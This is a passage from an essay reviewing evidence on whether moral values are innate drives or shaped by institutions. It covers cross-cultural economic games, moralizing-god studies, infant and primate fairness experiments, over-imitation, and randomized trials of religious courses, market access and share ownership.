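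Narrow moral concern may be widespread. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge a series of wrongs. People tended to judge an act less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had said it was acceptable. A tendency to care most about wrongs close to home could therefore be as good a candidate for a drive as any of the seven morals. Institutions might well change how far that concern extends, for example when a church calls strangers brothers or a market makes them customers.

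## Economic games played in many societies

Ethnographers seldom see how a villager treats a stranger when nobody else is watching. Economists and anthropologists create such encounters through games played for real money. Players never learn who their partners are and play with them only once, so generosity can't win them friends or a good reputation.

### How the games work

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used three games. In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money, called the stake, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer. Before hearing it, they state which offers they would accept, in steps of 10 per cent of the stake. If they have ruled out the actual offer, neither player gets anything.

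The Third-Party Punishment Game adds an onlooker to the Dictator Game. The onlooker receives half as much as the stake and can spend a fifth of it to punish the first player, who then loses three times what the onlooker spent. Suppose that the stake is $100 and that the first player offers $20 in each game:

| Game | What the others do | First player gets | Second player gets | Onlooker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
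| Dictator | Nothing | $80 | $20 | – |
| Ultimatum | Second player accepts | $80 | $20 | – |
| Ultimatum | Second player refuses | $0 | $0 | – |
| Third-Party Punishment | Onlooker does not punish | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Third-Party Punishment | Onlooker pays $10 to punish | $50 | $20 | $40 |

People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer and never pay to punish anyone. Knowing this, first players would offer as little as the rules allow.

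An offer in the Ultimatum Game reflects both generosity and fear of refusal. In the Dictator Game the recipient cannot refuse, which removes that fear, much as abolishing the fine did in the honesty model. The Dictator Game is therefore the best of the three games for revealing a standard that people hold for its own sake.

### Markets, world religions and generosity

Henrich and colleagues played the games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities in Colombia, workers in Accra and residents of rural Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage. The researchers taught each person the rules individually and tested their understanding. They measured each community's market integration as the average share of calories that its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The population averages ranged from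 0 per cent among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri.

For each 20-point rise in market integration, offers rose by about 2 to 3.4 percentage points of the stake, depending on the game. The researchers adjusted these figures for religion, age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The rise was steepest in the Dictator Game, where players cannot be penalised for a low offer. Average offers in that game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the stake, and market integration accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between the 15 averages. But market integration and all the other variables together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in what individual players gave.

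Two peoples of Papua New Guinea do not fit the pattern. The Au buy about 1 per cent of their calories, yet they made fairly high offers in an earlier round of the project. Henrich and colleagues therefore added the Sursurunga, who also buy little of their food, and found them generous too. Evidently people can learn to make generous offers even where they trade little in markets.

In the earlier round, Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues (2005), in *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, found that play often resembled everyday life. Some Au players refused offers of more than half the stake, which makes sense where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Orma herders in Kenya played a different game, in which people contribute to a common fund, and nicknamed it *harambee*, after the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. These players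 seem to have matched the game to a familiar situation and followed the rule for that situation.

The results for religion are weaker. Henrich and colleagues found that people who professed Christianity or Islam offered about 6 points more in the Dictator Game and 10 points more in the Ultimatum Game than people who followed a local religion or none. In the Third-Party Punishment Game the difference was close to zero. But on average 89 per cent of a population professed one of the two religions, and in eight of the 15 populations everyone sampled did. The Hadza were the only population in which nobody did, but they were also the only one that bought no food, so they don't help much in separating the influence of religion from that of markets. Once the researchers adjusted for continent, the difference in offers disappeared. They rightly describe any conclusion about religion as tentative.

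### Who punishes

Henrich and colleagues predicted that people would be more willing to punish in larger communities. In a village of 50, everyone soon hears who has been mean and can refuse to help that person later. Such news spreads less well among thousands of people, so fairness there depends more on people who will pay to punish someone they may never meet again.

For each player who could punish, the researchers recorded the lowest offer, up to half the stake, that the player would leave unpunished. They then estimated how this minimum changed with community size, holding other characteristics at their averages. In a community of 50, the most common minimum was zero, meaning the player would not punish any offer. In a community of 5,000, it was half the stake. The pattern appeared in both games that allow punishment.

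Henrich and colleagues found no link between market integration and punishment in the Third-Party Punishment Game. In the Ultimatum Game, people in more market-integrated communities were, if anything, more willing to accept low offers. These results weaken the objection that people who live by markets offer more only because they expect their neighbours to punish them. The researchers also tested that objection directly by adding each population's average willingness to punish to their analysis of offers, and the link between markets and offers did not change.

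Oddly, adding an onlooker who could punish usually lowered offers compared with the Dictator Game. Henrich and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps a penalty leads some players to treat a stingy offer as something they can pay for. If so, the institution would be weakening the standard it is supposed to protect.

### Gods who watch and punish

Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, asked 591 people how much a particular god knows about what people do and how much it punishes them for it. Asking only whether someone is a Christian or a Muslim would have revealed little about what they believe. The researchers worked at the same eight sites where people listed the qualities of a good and a bad person.

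The participants then played the Random Allocation Game, which tests whether people follow a rule when they could safely break it. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. For each coin, the player privately chooses a cup and rolls the die. One colour means the coin goes into the chosen cup, and the other means it goes into the opposite cup. Honest players put about 15 coins in each cup. Since nobody else knows which cup the player chose, a player who wants to favour one cup can ignore the die.

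One cup was for an anonymous person of the same religion in a distant village. The other was for the player or, in a second round, for a fellow believer nearby. The more punishing and knowledgeable people thought their god was, the more coins they gave to the distant believer.

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues extended this work to 2,228 people in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019). They added sites, a Dictator Game with ten coins, and recipients from other religions. The 2,228 people include the original 591, so the larger result is only partly an independent check on the first.

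Lang and colleagues used four yes-or-no questions to score each person from 0 to 1 on belief that the god watches and punishes people. In the Random Allocation Game, players divided 30 coins between themselves and a distant believer. The odds that a coin went to the distant believer were 26 per cent higher for players with the highest score than for those with the lowest. For example, if a player with the lowest score gave 14 coins, a similar player with the highest score would give nearly 16. In the Dictator Game, players with the highest score gave up to 1.25 more coins out of ten than those with the lowest. The estimates are uncertain, and the true effects could be very small. Belief that the god *rewards* people made no clear difference.

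The results for outsiders were mixed:

- **Self against outsider.** Belief in a punishing god had no reliable link with rule-breaking in the Random Allocation Game. In the Dictator Game, believers gave outsiders up to 1.23 more coins, but this result was statistically clear only after the researchers adjusted for how close and how similar people felt to the other group.
- **Distant believer against outsider.** The researchers expected believers to favour their own side. The averages leaned that way, but too weakly to be distinguished from chance. Belief tended to go with more coins for outsiders at Christian sites and fewer at the others, although there were too few sites to make much of this.

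The 1.23 extra coins for outsiders are almost equal to the 1.25 for distant believers. So the Dictator Game results give little reason to think that belief in punishing gods widens concern only to fellow believers. But Lang and colleagues chose outsiders who were not in direct conflict with the players' own group, and people might well treat an enemy differently.

These beliefs may not cause the sharing. Richerson, commenting on the 2016 results in *The Christian Century*, suggested that belief in moralizing gods may accompany stronger institutions, and that fear of hell may not be the cause. Lang and colleagues partly answer this, because they compared people within the same site and adjusted for each person's opinion of the police. But people who believe in a stern god may also attend more services or have stricter parents, and either might explain why they share more.

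To vary the influence of religion, the researchers also randomly assigned some players at most sites to receive a reminder of the moralizing god, such as a religious picture or a temple setting. These players gave distant believers no more than the other players did. Lang and colleagues point out that players without a reminder already shared almost equally, which left little room for an increase, and that every player saw cup labels that mentioned religion.

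Bendixen and colleagues later analyzed the project's data in *Gods are watching and so what?* and found no reliable link across the sites between how much people cooperate and whether they think their god cares about morality. If belief in divine punishment matters but belief in the god's moral concern does not, fear is the likelier explanation. Believers would then be cooperating because they expect to be punished even when no human catches them. By Bowles's test, this looks more like a change in incentives than a change in values, unless people keep sharing after they lose their faith.

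### Hunters and wage earners in Greenland

Populations that differ in market integration also differ in their schools, governments and histories. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing people within the same villages in Greenland, where some live largely by hunting and fishing while their neighbours earn wages and buy food at the supermarket. No roads connect the towns and settlements, so most people have a clear sense of who belongs to their community.

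Agneman (2020) describes an earlier version of the study in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*. In 13 towns and settlements, 543 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received 10 Danish kroner for a one, 20 for a two, and so on up to 60 for a six. Honest players would average 35 kroner. Nobody could tell whether a particular player had lied, but a large group with an average well above 35 almost certainly included some liars.

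Whatever a player did not receive out of the 60 kroner went to another participant. The researchers randomly varied what they told players about this:

| What players knew | Average payment claimed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about another recipient | 39.0 kroner |
| Another participant would get the rest | 38.7 kroner |
| Someone from their own town or settlement would get the rest | 35.1 kroner |

People in the first two groups exaggerated, but those in the third, where a fellow villager would lose by it, did not. The difference came from people outside the market economy. In the third group, those who got at least half their food from hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing claimed 6.9 kroner less, and those who fished, hunted or worked on boats for a living claimed 10.5 kroner less. People in the market economy were about equally honest in all three groups.

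The hunters had a standard of honesty, and they kept to it when cheating would cost a neighbour. If markets explain the difference, they made that standard apply to more people. That fits the two-way view better than a strong origin view, under which market participants should hold a standard that the hunters lack altogether.

*The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, draws the larger conclusion stated in its title, but several features of the study make that conclusion premature. None of the three groups was told that the loser would be an outsider. In the first group, players who lied may have thought they were taking money from a university project, which is different from cheating a person in the next town. The "modern" jobs included teaching, health care and public administration, so regular dealings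 with strangers may matter more than buying and selling. Only 104 participants had traditional jobs, or about 35 for each version of the game.

People with strong loyalties to their village may also choose to become hunters. To check for this, Agneman repeated the analysis with people who still lived where they were born, since they had less choice of occupation. Another check compared people by the size of their birthplace and how many of their parents came from small settlements, which nobody chooses but which help to predict who lives traditionally. Both checks pointed in the same direction as the main result, but the second was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Growing up in a tiny settlement might also make people loyal to their neighbours whatever work they later do. Agneman thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that markets are the cause. I think it only makes that more plausible.

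### What the games measure

Few small communities have a custom for dividing cash with an anonymous partner. Hadza hunters share the meat of large animals widely, so a low offer from a Hadza player is poor evidence of selfishness. It may show only that no local rule seems to apply. In a commentary on *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber warned that researchers who ignore how people interpret an artificial task may exaggerate the psychological differences between societies or miss real ones.

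Henrich and colleagues accept much of this. They used cash and anonymity because these bring to mind the norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. They think the games measure how such norms interact with evolved psychology, and that researchers should be wary of treating results from industrial societies as direct evidence about human nature. They acknowledge that some players may doubt that their choices are secret, or worry about what the experimenter thinks of them. But they ran versions with extra secrecy, and concluded that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain the main results.

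Their defence makes the offers harder to use as evidence about values. If cash and anonymity make the game feel like a market, generous players in Accra may only be showing that they know how to behave in a market, and the game cannot serve as Bowles's test. But no market requires people to give a stranger nearly half a day's wage for nothing, so it is hard to say which market rule they would be following.

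Lost letters avoid some of this difficulty because the people who find them do not know they are in an experiment. In a study quoted by Marginal Revolution, Delia Baldassarri left letters across Italy and counted how many people sent them on. More letters came back from areas where market exchange was dominant, and where people were more helpful to insiders, they were also more helpful to outsiders. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to games, though Italian regions differ in many ways besides their markets.

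Other critics asked how much the norms explain. Baumard and colleagues objected that Henrich's group had neglected evolved psychology, while Delton and colleagues defended explanations based on kinship and reciprocity. In *Response—Evolution of Fairness* (2010), Henrich's group denied that they considered evolved psychology unimportant. They argued that kinship and reciprocity alone cannot explain the growth of cooperation over the past 10,000 years, or how much societies differ. Results from the Dictator Game give some support to both sides. Even the least generous population gave away about a quarter of the stake, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fairness to strangers began with markets. But the most generous gave nearly twice as much, and a psychology common to all 15 populations cannot explain that gap unless their circumstances also differed.

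Those circumstances need not be cultural. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found that cooperation varied considerably between villages of a single people in India, the Pahari Korwa. They argued that local conditions, such as village size, may explain differences that other researchers attribute to culture. Henrich and colleagues (2012) replied that Lamba and Mace had incorrectly compared the variation between villages with the variation between societies, and that the corrected figures supported the opposite conclusion. They added that people learn different expectations for different situations, and that norms can evolve in response to local conditions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a link between village conditions and generosity no longer counts against a cultural explanation.

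These communities also weren't assigned to their markets at random. Traders may prefer places where people already deal fairly with strangers, and buyers may avoid a village with a reputation for cheating. Henrich and colleagues think that markets and market norms developed together, each making the other more workable. Their games would give much the same results if fairness had come first in some villages and trade in others.

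## What infants, children and other primates show

Every adult who played those games had lived for decades with some local mix of markets, churches and village rules. Babies, monkeys and apes have not taken part in such institutions. If they show a motive, no such institution taught it, so it may be a basic drive.

The inference has gaps. Even a six-month-old may have learned to like helpful people from the family that feeds and comforts it. Experience may also have shaped the behavior of laboratory animals, and most of the monkeys and apes discussed below had learned to trade tokens with humans. A motive that apes lack may still be a human drive, just as children everywhere talk although apes do not. Finding a motive in another species is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find it.

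### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden character with eyes that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a second character pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. The babies then reached for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper, as Medical Xpress (2007) reported. In another experiment, babies preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer.

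The babies had no stake in whether the climber reached the top. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom call this lack of a personal stake a crucial component of genuine moral judgement. Hamlin later argued in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* that people have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains later learning. This is a stronger claim than Mencius made, because he thought the sprouts of morality people are born with could wither.

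Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that the climber had bounced when it reached the top, and that babies might simply like bouncing. When the climber bounced after the hinderer's push instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015) replied that the climber's eyes have to point up the hill, or babies cannot tell what it wants. But Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, though their use of animated videos may have affected the result.

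The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use results from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the original version of the task, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

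The replication by Lucca and colleagues removes the best-known evidence for an innate moral core. The original result, in which 26 of 28 babies chose the helper, can't be a good estimate of how strongly babies in general prefer helpers in this task. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than it seemed, develops later or does not exist. The replication can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't show that babies have no preference for helpers.

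Some evidence still suggests that babies prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that babies looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a different scene involving a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, but babies also look at things because they find them odd. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews ten years of ManyBabies projects, warns that larger samples alone cannot fix the limitations of current methods. For now, babies' choices between puppets are not strong enough evidence that moral preferences are innate.

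### Getting less and getting more

Older children can show what they think of an unfair division by giving up their own treats to prevent it. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. An experimenter set out treats for two children sitting face to face, and one child could accept or reject the division. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some of the children who decided were offered one treat while their partner was offered four, and others were offered the reverse. Blake and colleagues compared how often children rejected these divisions with how often they rejected an equal division of one treat each.

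In all seven societies, children came to reject getting *less* than their partner, by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada but only by about ten in a Maya village in Mexico. Children came to reject getting *more* only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they did so several years later.

The first reaction is more likely to be a basic drive, although it may have little to do with fairness. A child who turns down one treat to stop a partner from getting four helps nobody. Blake and colleagues suggest that such children may be guarding their status against rivals. They cite earlier work that found young children in the West reject these divisions out of spite. The reaction's late start in Mexico would make sense if children in a small, close-knit village compete less.

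Giving up four treats because a partner would get only one is much harder to explain by self-interest, though an older child may be protecting a reputation. Blake and colleagues think culture has more influence here, and mention market integration as one possible cause. But their results don't fit that idea well. Children in Dakar, Senegal, a city of three million people who live largely by trade, services and wage labour, did not reject getting more than a partner, while children from farming villages in Uganda did. Western teachers and researchers often visited the Ugandan schools and may have encouraged equal sharing. Testing children at other schools nearby could check this. The study tested no one older than 15, so people in the other four societies may develop a dislike of getting more than others when they are adults.

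McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, found that children often refused a small reward when they could see a larger one, even if no other child would get it. They refused more often when a peer would get the larger reward, so the reaction was partly disappointment and partly comparison with others. Children almost never refused the larger reward for themselves unless a peer was there. Refusing the larger share, the reaction that varies most between societies, is therefore also the one that more clearly concerns other people.

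### Unequal pay for monkeys

A dislike of getting less than others may be a drive that is older than our species. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchin monkeys exchange tokens for food. When both monkeys got cucumber, they completed 95 per cent of the exchanges, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. The figure fell to 60 per cent when one monkey saw her partner get a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and to 20 per cent when the partner got a grape without doing anything for it. Some monkeys threw the cucumber away.

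These results came from only five monkeys, all female. Later studies reported similar reactions in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs, which *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists as evidence that inequity aversion is widespread. Other studies found no such reaction. Brosnan and her colleagues saw the effect in one group of 20 chimpanzees but not in another of 24.

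The monkeys may also have been disappointed rather than envious, since a monkey who sees a grape may lose interest in cucumber whoever gets the grape. To separate these explanations, researchers put the grape in an empty cage, or hold it up and then give both animals cucumber. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Converting their estimates into odds gives the following:

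| Comparison | Change in the odds that an animal refuses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does better, against all other trials | +29% | −3% to +72% |
| Better food in view, against no better food in view | +67% | +11% to +160% |
| Partner does better, against better food merely in view | 0% | −32% to +41% |

The last row has the most important result: once an animal had seen the better food, whether a partner got it made no detectable difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no effect of unequal treatment when they looked at chimpanzees and capuchins separately, but they had data on only 43 capuchins, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. They could not obtain data from seven eligible studies, only one of which had reported the effect. They also left out studies that used other tasks, including nearly all the work on dogs.

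Newer work leaves the question open. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) report that bonobos do show this aversion, whereas Ritov and colleagues had data on only five bonobos. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* notes that results for capuchins seem to change with minor details of the experiment or of the animals' housing, but a robust drive should be easier to find. The evidence from other primates therefore gives little support to the idea that human fairness grew out of an older dislike of getting less, though that dislike could have evolved in humans after their ancestors split from those of other apes.

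### When children start to follow local norms

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) examines when children begin to share as the adults around them do. The researchers tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from Hadza camps in Tanzania to Berlin. Each participant watched a video of a local adult talking about two options, then chose whether to keep two rewards or give one to an absent, anonymous peer. In the neutral version, the adult said that both options were acceptable. In six of the societies, other children heard that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the opposite.

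After the neutral video, about half the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with a fifth of the Hadza and of the Shuar in Ecuador. Young children's choices had little relation to those of local adults. They began to match at about age eight, and the match became statistically clear at nine or ten. Pune, in India, and Tanna, in Vanuatu, were exceptions, because older children there shared less than adults did. House and colleagues point out that adults in both places were evenly divided about which option was right, so children had no clear standard to learn.

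Both of the other videos changed what children did. By the study's estimates, a child with a 30 per cent chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 65 per cent chance after hearing that sharing was right, and about 14 per cent after hearing it was wrong. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded by the age of four, and those elsewhere responded reliably by six to eight. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), by House's group, found that children in six societies began to punish selfish players at a similar age, in middle childhood.

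Together with Blake and colleagues' results, this suggests that children everywhere develop a readiness to learn norms, while their society supplies the content. The best evidence that the content is local is that children shared less after watching the selfish video, in which an adult called selfishness right. The adults were therefore doing more than bringing out existing generosity. But children cannot be equally open to every norm, since they came to reject getting less in all seven societies Blake and colleagues studied.

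It is less clear that the children had acquired a value. They chose minutes after an adult on a screen had told them what was right, and the experimenter who laid out the tokens could see their choices. House and colleagues suspect that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix were just doing what adults wanted. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes another experiment, which shows that children can know a norm without caring much about following it. German children aged six to nine shared more when an adult told them to share as they thought they *ought* to than when told to share as they *wished*.

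By Bowles's test, a value should survive a change of setting. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites two results that come closer to meeting that test. Children who had taken part in a mentoring programme were still more helpful and generous than a comparison group two years later. In middle childhood, children who had been randomly assigned to a preschool preferred more equal divisions. The comparison children presumably had the same readiness to learn, so the programmes must have added something.

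The readiness might also not be specific to norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* questions whether early norm-following requires a specialised capacity that evolved for the purpose. If children learn norms the way they learn other things, partly because they want approval, then the wish for approval is the drive. The two-way view can accept either answer. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that children start out generous. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds marked selfishness in early childhood, and in several studies children shared less than researchers have seen some apes share. Adults then press preschool children to give things up, much as Xunzi would have recommended.

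### Copying useless steps

A disposition towards rites should make people repeat actions that have no practical effect. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found something like this with a transparent puzzle box. An experimenter performed several actions to get a reward out of the box, some of which visibly had no effect. Chimpanzees left those actions out, but three- and four-year-old children copied them. Psychologists call copying such actions over-imitation, and *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that tests on bonobos and orangutans have not found it either. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a three-year-old who twisted a pin 161 times, although twisting it did nothing.

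The children may have thought that the useless steps worked, or that the experimenter wanted them done. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. Of 100 people who had watched someone open a box, 84 copied at least some of the useless actions, whereas only 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration performed any. Adults copied the useless actions as much as children did, so the copying is not a confusion that people outgrow.

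Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects, so the children were unlikely to misunderstand what an action did. Copying increased between the ages of five and eight. Older children copied more from a person in the room than from a video of the same actions, so they probably had a social motive. Yet they copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which would be surprising if they were trying to please the demonstrator.

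Such copying could help a rite survive after everyone has forgotten its purpose. It does not explain why anyone invents rites, the question Xunzi left open about the first sages. It also does not explain why people keep up demanding rites, because tapping a box takes a second, while a Wednesday fast means going hungry all day.

The tendency may also be less universal than the early studies implied. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that the non-Western participants in earlier studies came from peoples with long contact with the West. They gave a similar task to Aka hunter-gatherers and Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. Among those who retrieved the reward, 60 per cent of Aka children ignored the demonstrated method and went straight for the goal, compared with 15 per cent of Ngandu children and 11 per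 cent of Aka adults. Aka children evidently overimitate less than Aka adults. If they acquire the habit as they grow up, living among people who perform rites may help teach children to copy those rites.

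## Experiments that change people's religion, markets, rites or stories

Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up with or without rites, but they can offer a religious course in some communities and not others, give shares to some voters, or compare pilgrims who won a visa lottery with applicants who lost it. Because chance decides who is in each group, people's earlier values can't explain the differences between groups, but researchers still have to work out what has changed. People may have acquired a new standard or given more weight to an old one, or they may have learned a fact that makes different conduct sensible.

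### A religious course in the Philippines

International Care Ministries, an evangelical charity, teaches Christian values, health and ways of earning a living to very poor Filipino families. In *Randomizing religion* (2021), Bryan, Choi and Karlan studied a version of its course in which communities were randomly assigned to receive the whole course, only the religious lessons, only the health and livelihood lessons, or nothing. Comparing the whole course with the health and livelihood lessons alone, and the religious lessons with nothing, isolates the effect of about half an hour of religious teaching a week for 15 weeks.

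The first results covered 6,276 households. Six months after the course ended, those who had received the religious lessons were more religious and earned about 9 per cent more than those who had not. They did not work significantly more, consume more or report greater satisfaction with life, and they rated their relative economic standing lower. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lessons may have raised incomes by making people persevere more, but this explanation is tentative because they reached it by exploring the data afterwards.

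People who have just had free lessons from a church may exaggerate their faith to please an interviewer. To guard against this, the researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many were true of them. Some lists contained an extra statement about religion. The researchers could estimate the share of people who agreed with it from how much higher the average count was on those lists, without anyone having to reveal their own answer to it.

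Thirty months after the course, people who had taken the religious lessons were no longer more religious than those who hadn't, but they were still less likely to call themselves Catholic. The Philippines is overwhelmingly Christian, so the course mostly strengthened a faith people already had, and only for a while. Durkheim would have expected this effect to fade, because he thought ideals weaken unless gatherings renew them. The change in denomination lasted longer, but people can change churches without changing their standards.

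### Religious words and calls to prayer

Psychologists have tried a much cheaper way of varying religion. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan asked 50 people to unscramble short sentences. For half the people, some sentences contained words such as "divine" and "prophet". Each person then divided ten dollars with an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave an average of $4.22, and the others gave $1.84.

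This is a huge effect for a word puzzle, and it has not held up well. Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with about 650 people and found no effect. The next year, Shariff and colleagues combined 93 experiments on religious reminders, which psychologists call religious priming, and found an average effect on religious people but no reliable effect on nonreligious people. Journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. One statistical correction for that bias removes the effect on generosity, while another leaves some of it. The religious reminders that Lang and colleagues used in their 15-society study did not make people more generous to distant believers.

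Even if priming works, it can hardly create a value, since a word puzzle can only bring to mind what people already believe. *Does religious priming induce greater prejudice* (Snell, 2022) mentions the usual explanation for the link between priming and generosity, which is that the words remind believers that a god is watching. That would change believers' incentives, though only in their own minds.

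A field experiment by Erik Duhaime in Marrakesh suggests that such reminders may work only briefly. He offered 69 shopkeepers a choice between money for themselves and a larger sum for charity. All of those asked while the call to prayer was audible chose the most charitable option, compared with about 60 per cent of those asked at other times. The shopkeepers had heard the call five times a day, presumably since childhood. If each call had permanently added to their generosity, the timing of the offer should have made little difference.

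### Free rides to market

The most direct test of whether markets change values took place around Kananga, a city of over a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The region's roads are so bad that many villagers walk for days to reach the city, or don't go at all. For *How Market Access Shapes Wellbeing and Values*, Sievert, Nunn and colleagues (2026) worked with a local organisation that offered villagers free motorcycle rides to the city's largest market one day a week for six months.

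*Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for the trial. The researchers chose 300 small villages and divided them into three groups by lot. In 100 villages, three randomly chosen couples received rides to the market. In another 100, couples received rides to the city and an invitation to join a church congregation there. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. The researchers also surveyed the couples' friends and other villagers to see whether any effects spread.

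Nine months after the rides ended, household incomes were 16 per cent higher in the market group, because people had made lasting contacts with city traders and sold more cash crops. They also rated religious faith as less important and less useful for getting on in life. They valued hard work, productivity, education, income and saving more, and felt more control over what happened to them. On average, though, they were less happy with their lives and felt further from the income they wanted.

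This is good evidence that access to a market can change people's priorities within about a year. The change outlasted the rides, although people still had their new trading contacts and so had not left the market. The comparison with the church group helps rule out the city itself as the cause. For the result about faith, the villages that received nothing are a better comparison, because inviting people to church may well have made them more religious.

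The villagers came to think both that faith matters less for success, which is a belief about what works, and that it matters less in general, which is a change in how they rank their values. One change may have led to the other. If people had prayed partly for prosperity and then found a better way to get it, they would rely less on prayer, as Singh's theory of subjective selection predicts. To test this, researchers could check whether faith lost as much importance among people who had never expected it to make them richer.

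In Congo and the Philippines, people earned more but felt worse off relative to others. Sievert and colleagues think the villagers were comparing themselves with richer people, and those who gained little from trade suffered most. Rousseau argued in the eighteenth century that conveniences turn into needs once people are used to them. The wish to keep up with others may well be a drive, but the market seems to have changed how much people considered enough.

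Economists usually judge markets by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Jaravel and colleagues pointed out that if markets also change those preferences, economists have to decide whether to judge by the old ones or the new ones. But they doubted that trips to a city market would have effects like those Durkheim attributed to the rise of industrial society. The villagers had bought and sold things before, and the rides gave them access to a bigger market.

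### Shares in Israel and England

Most people in rich countries already live by buying and selling, but many have never owned shares. Jha and Shayo (2019) took advantage of this in *Valuing Peace*. Before the Israeli election of March 2015, they randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Separate surveys, which participants did not connect with the trading, tracked their politics.

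In the control group, 25 per cent voted for parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians. Being assigned the assets raised that share by 4 to 6 percentage points and lowered the share voting for parties sceptical of talks from 36 per cent by 4 to 5 points. The effect on voting intentions persisted a year later.

The effect on votes for peace was at least as strong among participants who had to give up their assets before election day, which suggests that they were not simply voting to raise the price of their shares. Participants had also come to expect greater economic benefits from a peace agreement, and to pay more attention to the economy relative to security. These two changes statistically account for about 30 per cent of the increase in support for peace initiatives. That portion, at least, looks like a change in beliefs about consequences, since a voter who has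 always wanted a safe and prosperous country can decide that peace talks are the way to get one.

Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with 2,700 adults in England, 60 per cent of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave 1,560 randomly chosen participants £50 to invest over six weeks, some in company shares and others in assets tied to the results of American baseball teams. Another group traded shares with fantasy money. They measured social and economic values with questions about inequality, redistribution, personal responsibility and the role of luck in success.

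*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' own summary in VoxEU, reports that people who traded with real money moved to the right by 9 to 12 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The shift largely persisted a year later. It was clearest for people who traded real shares, smaller and statistically uncertain for the baseball assets, and undetectable for fantasy money. It differed little between participants who made money and those who lost it, so gratitude for a profit is not a good explanation.

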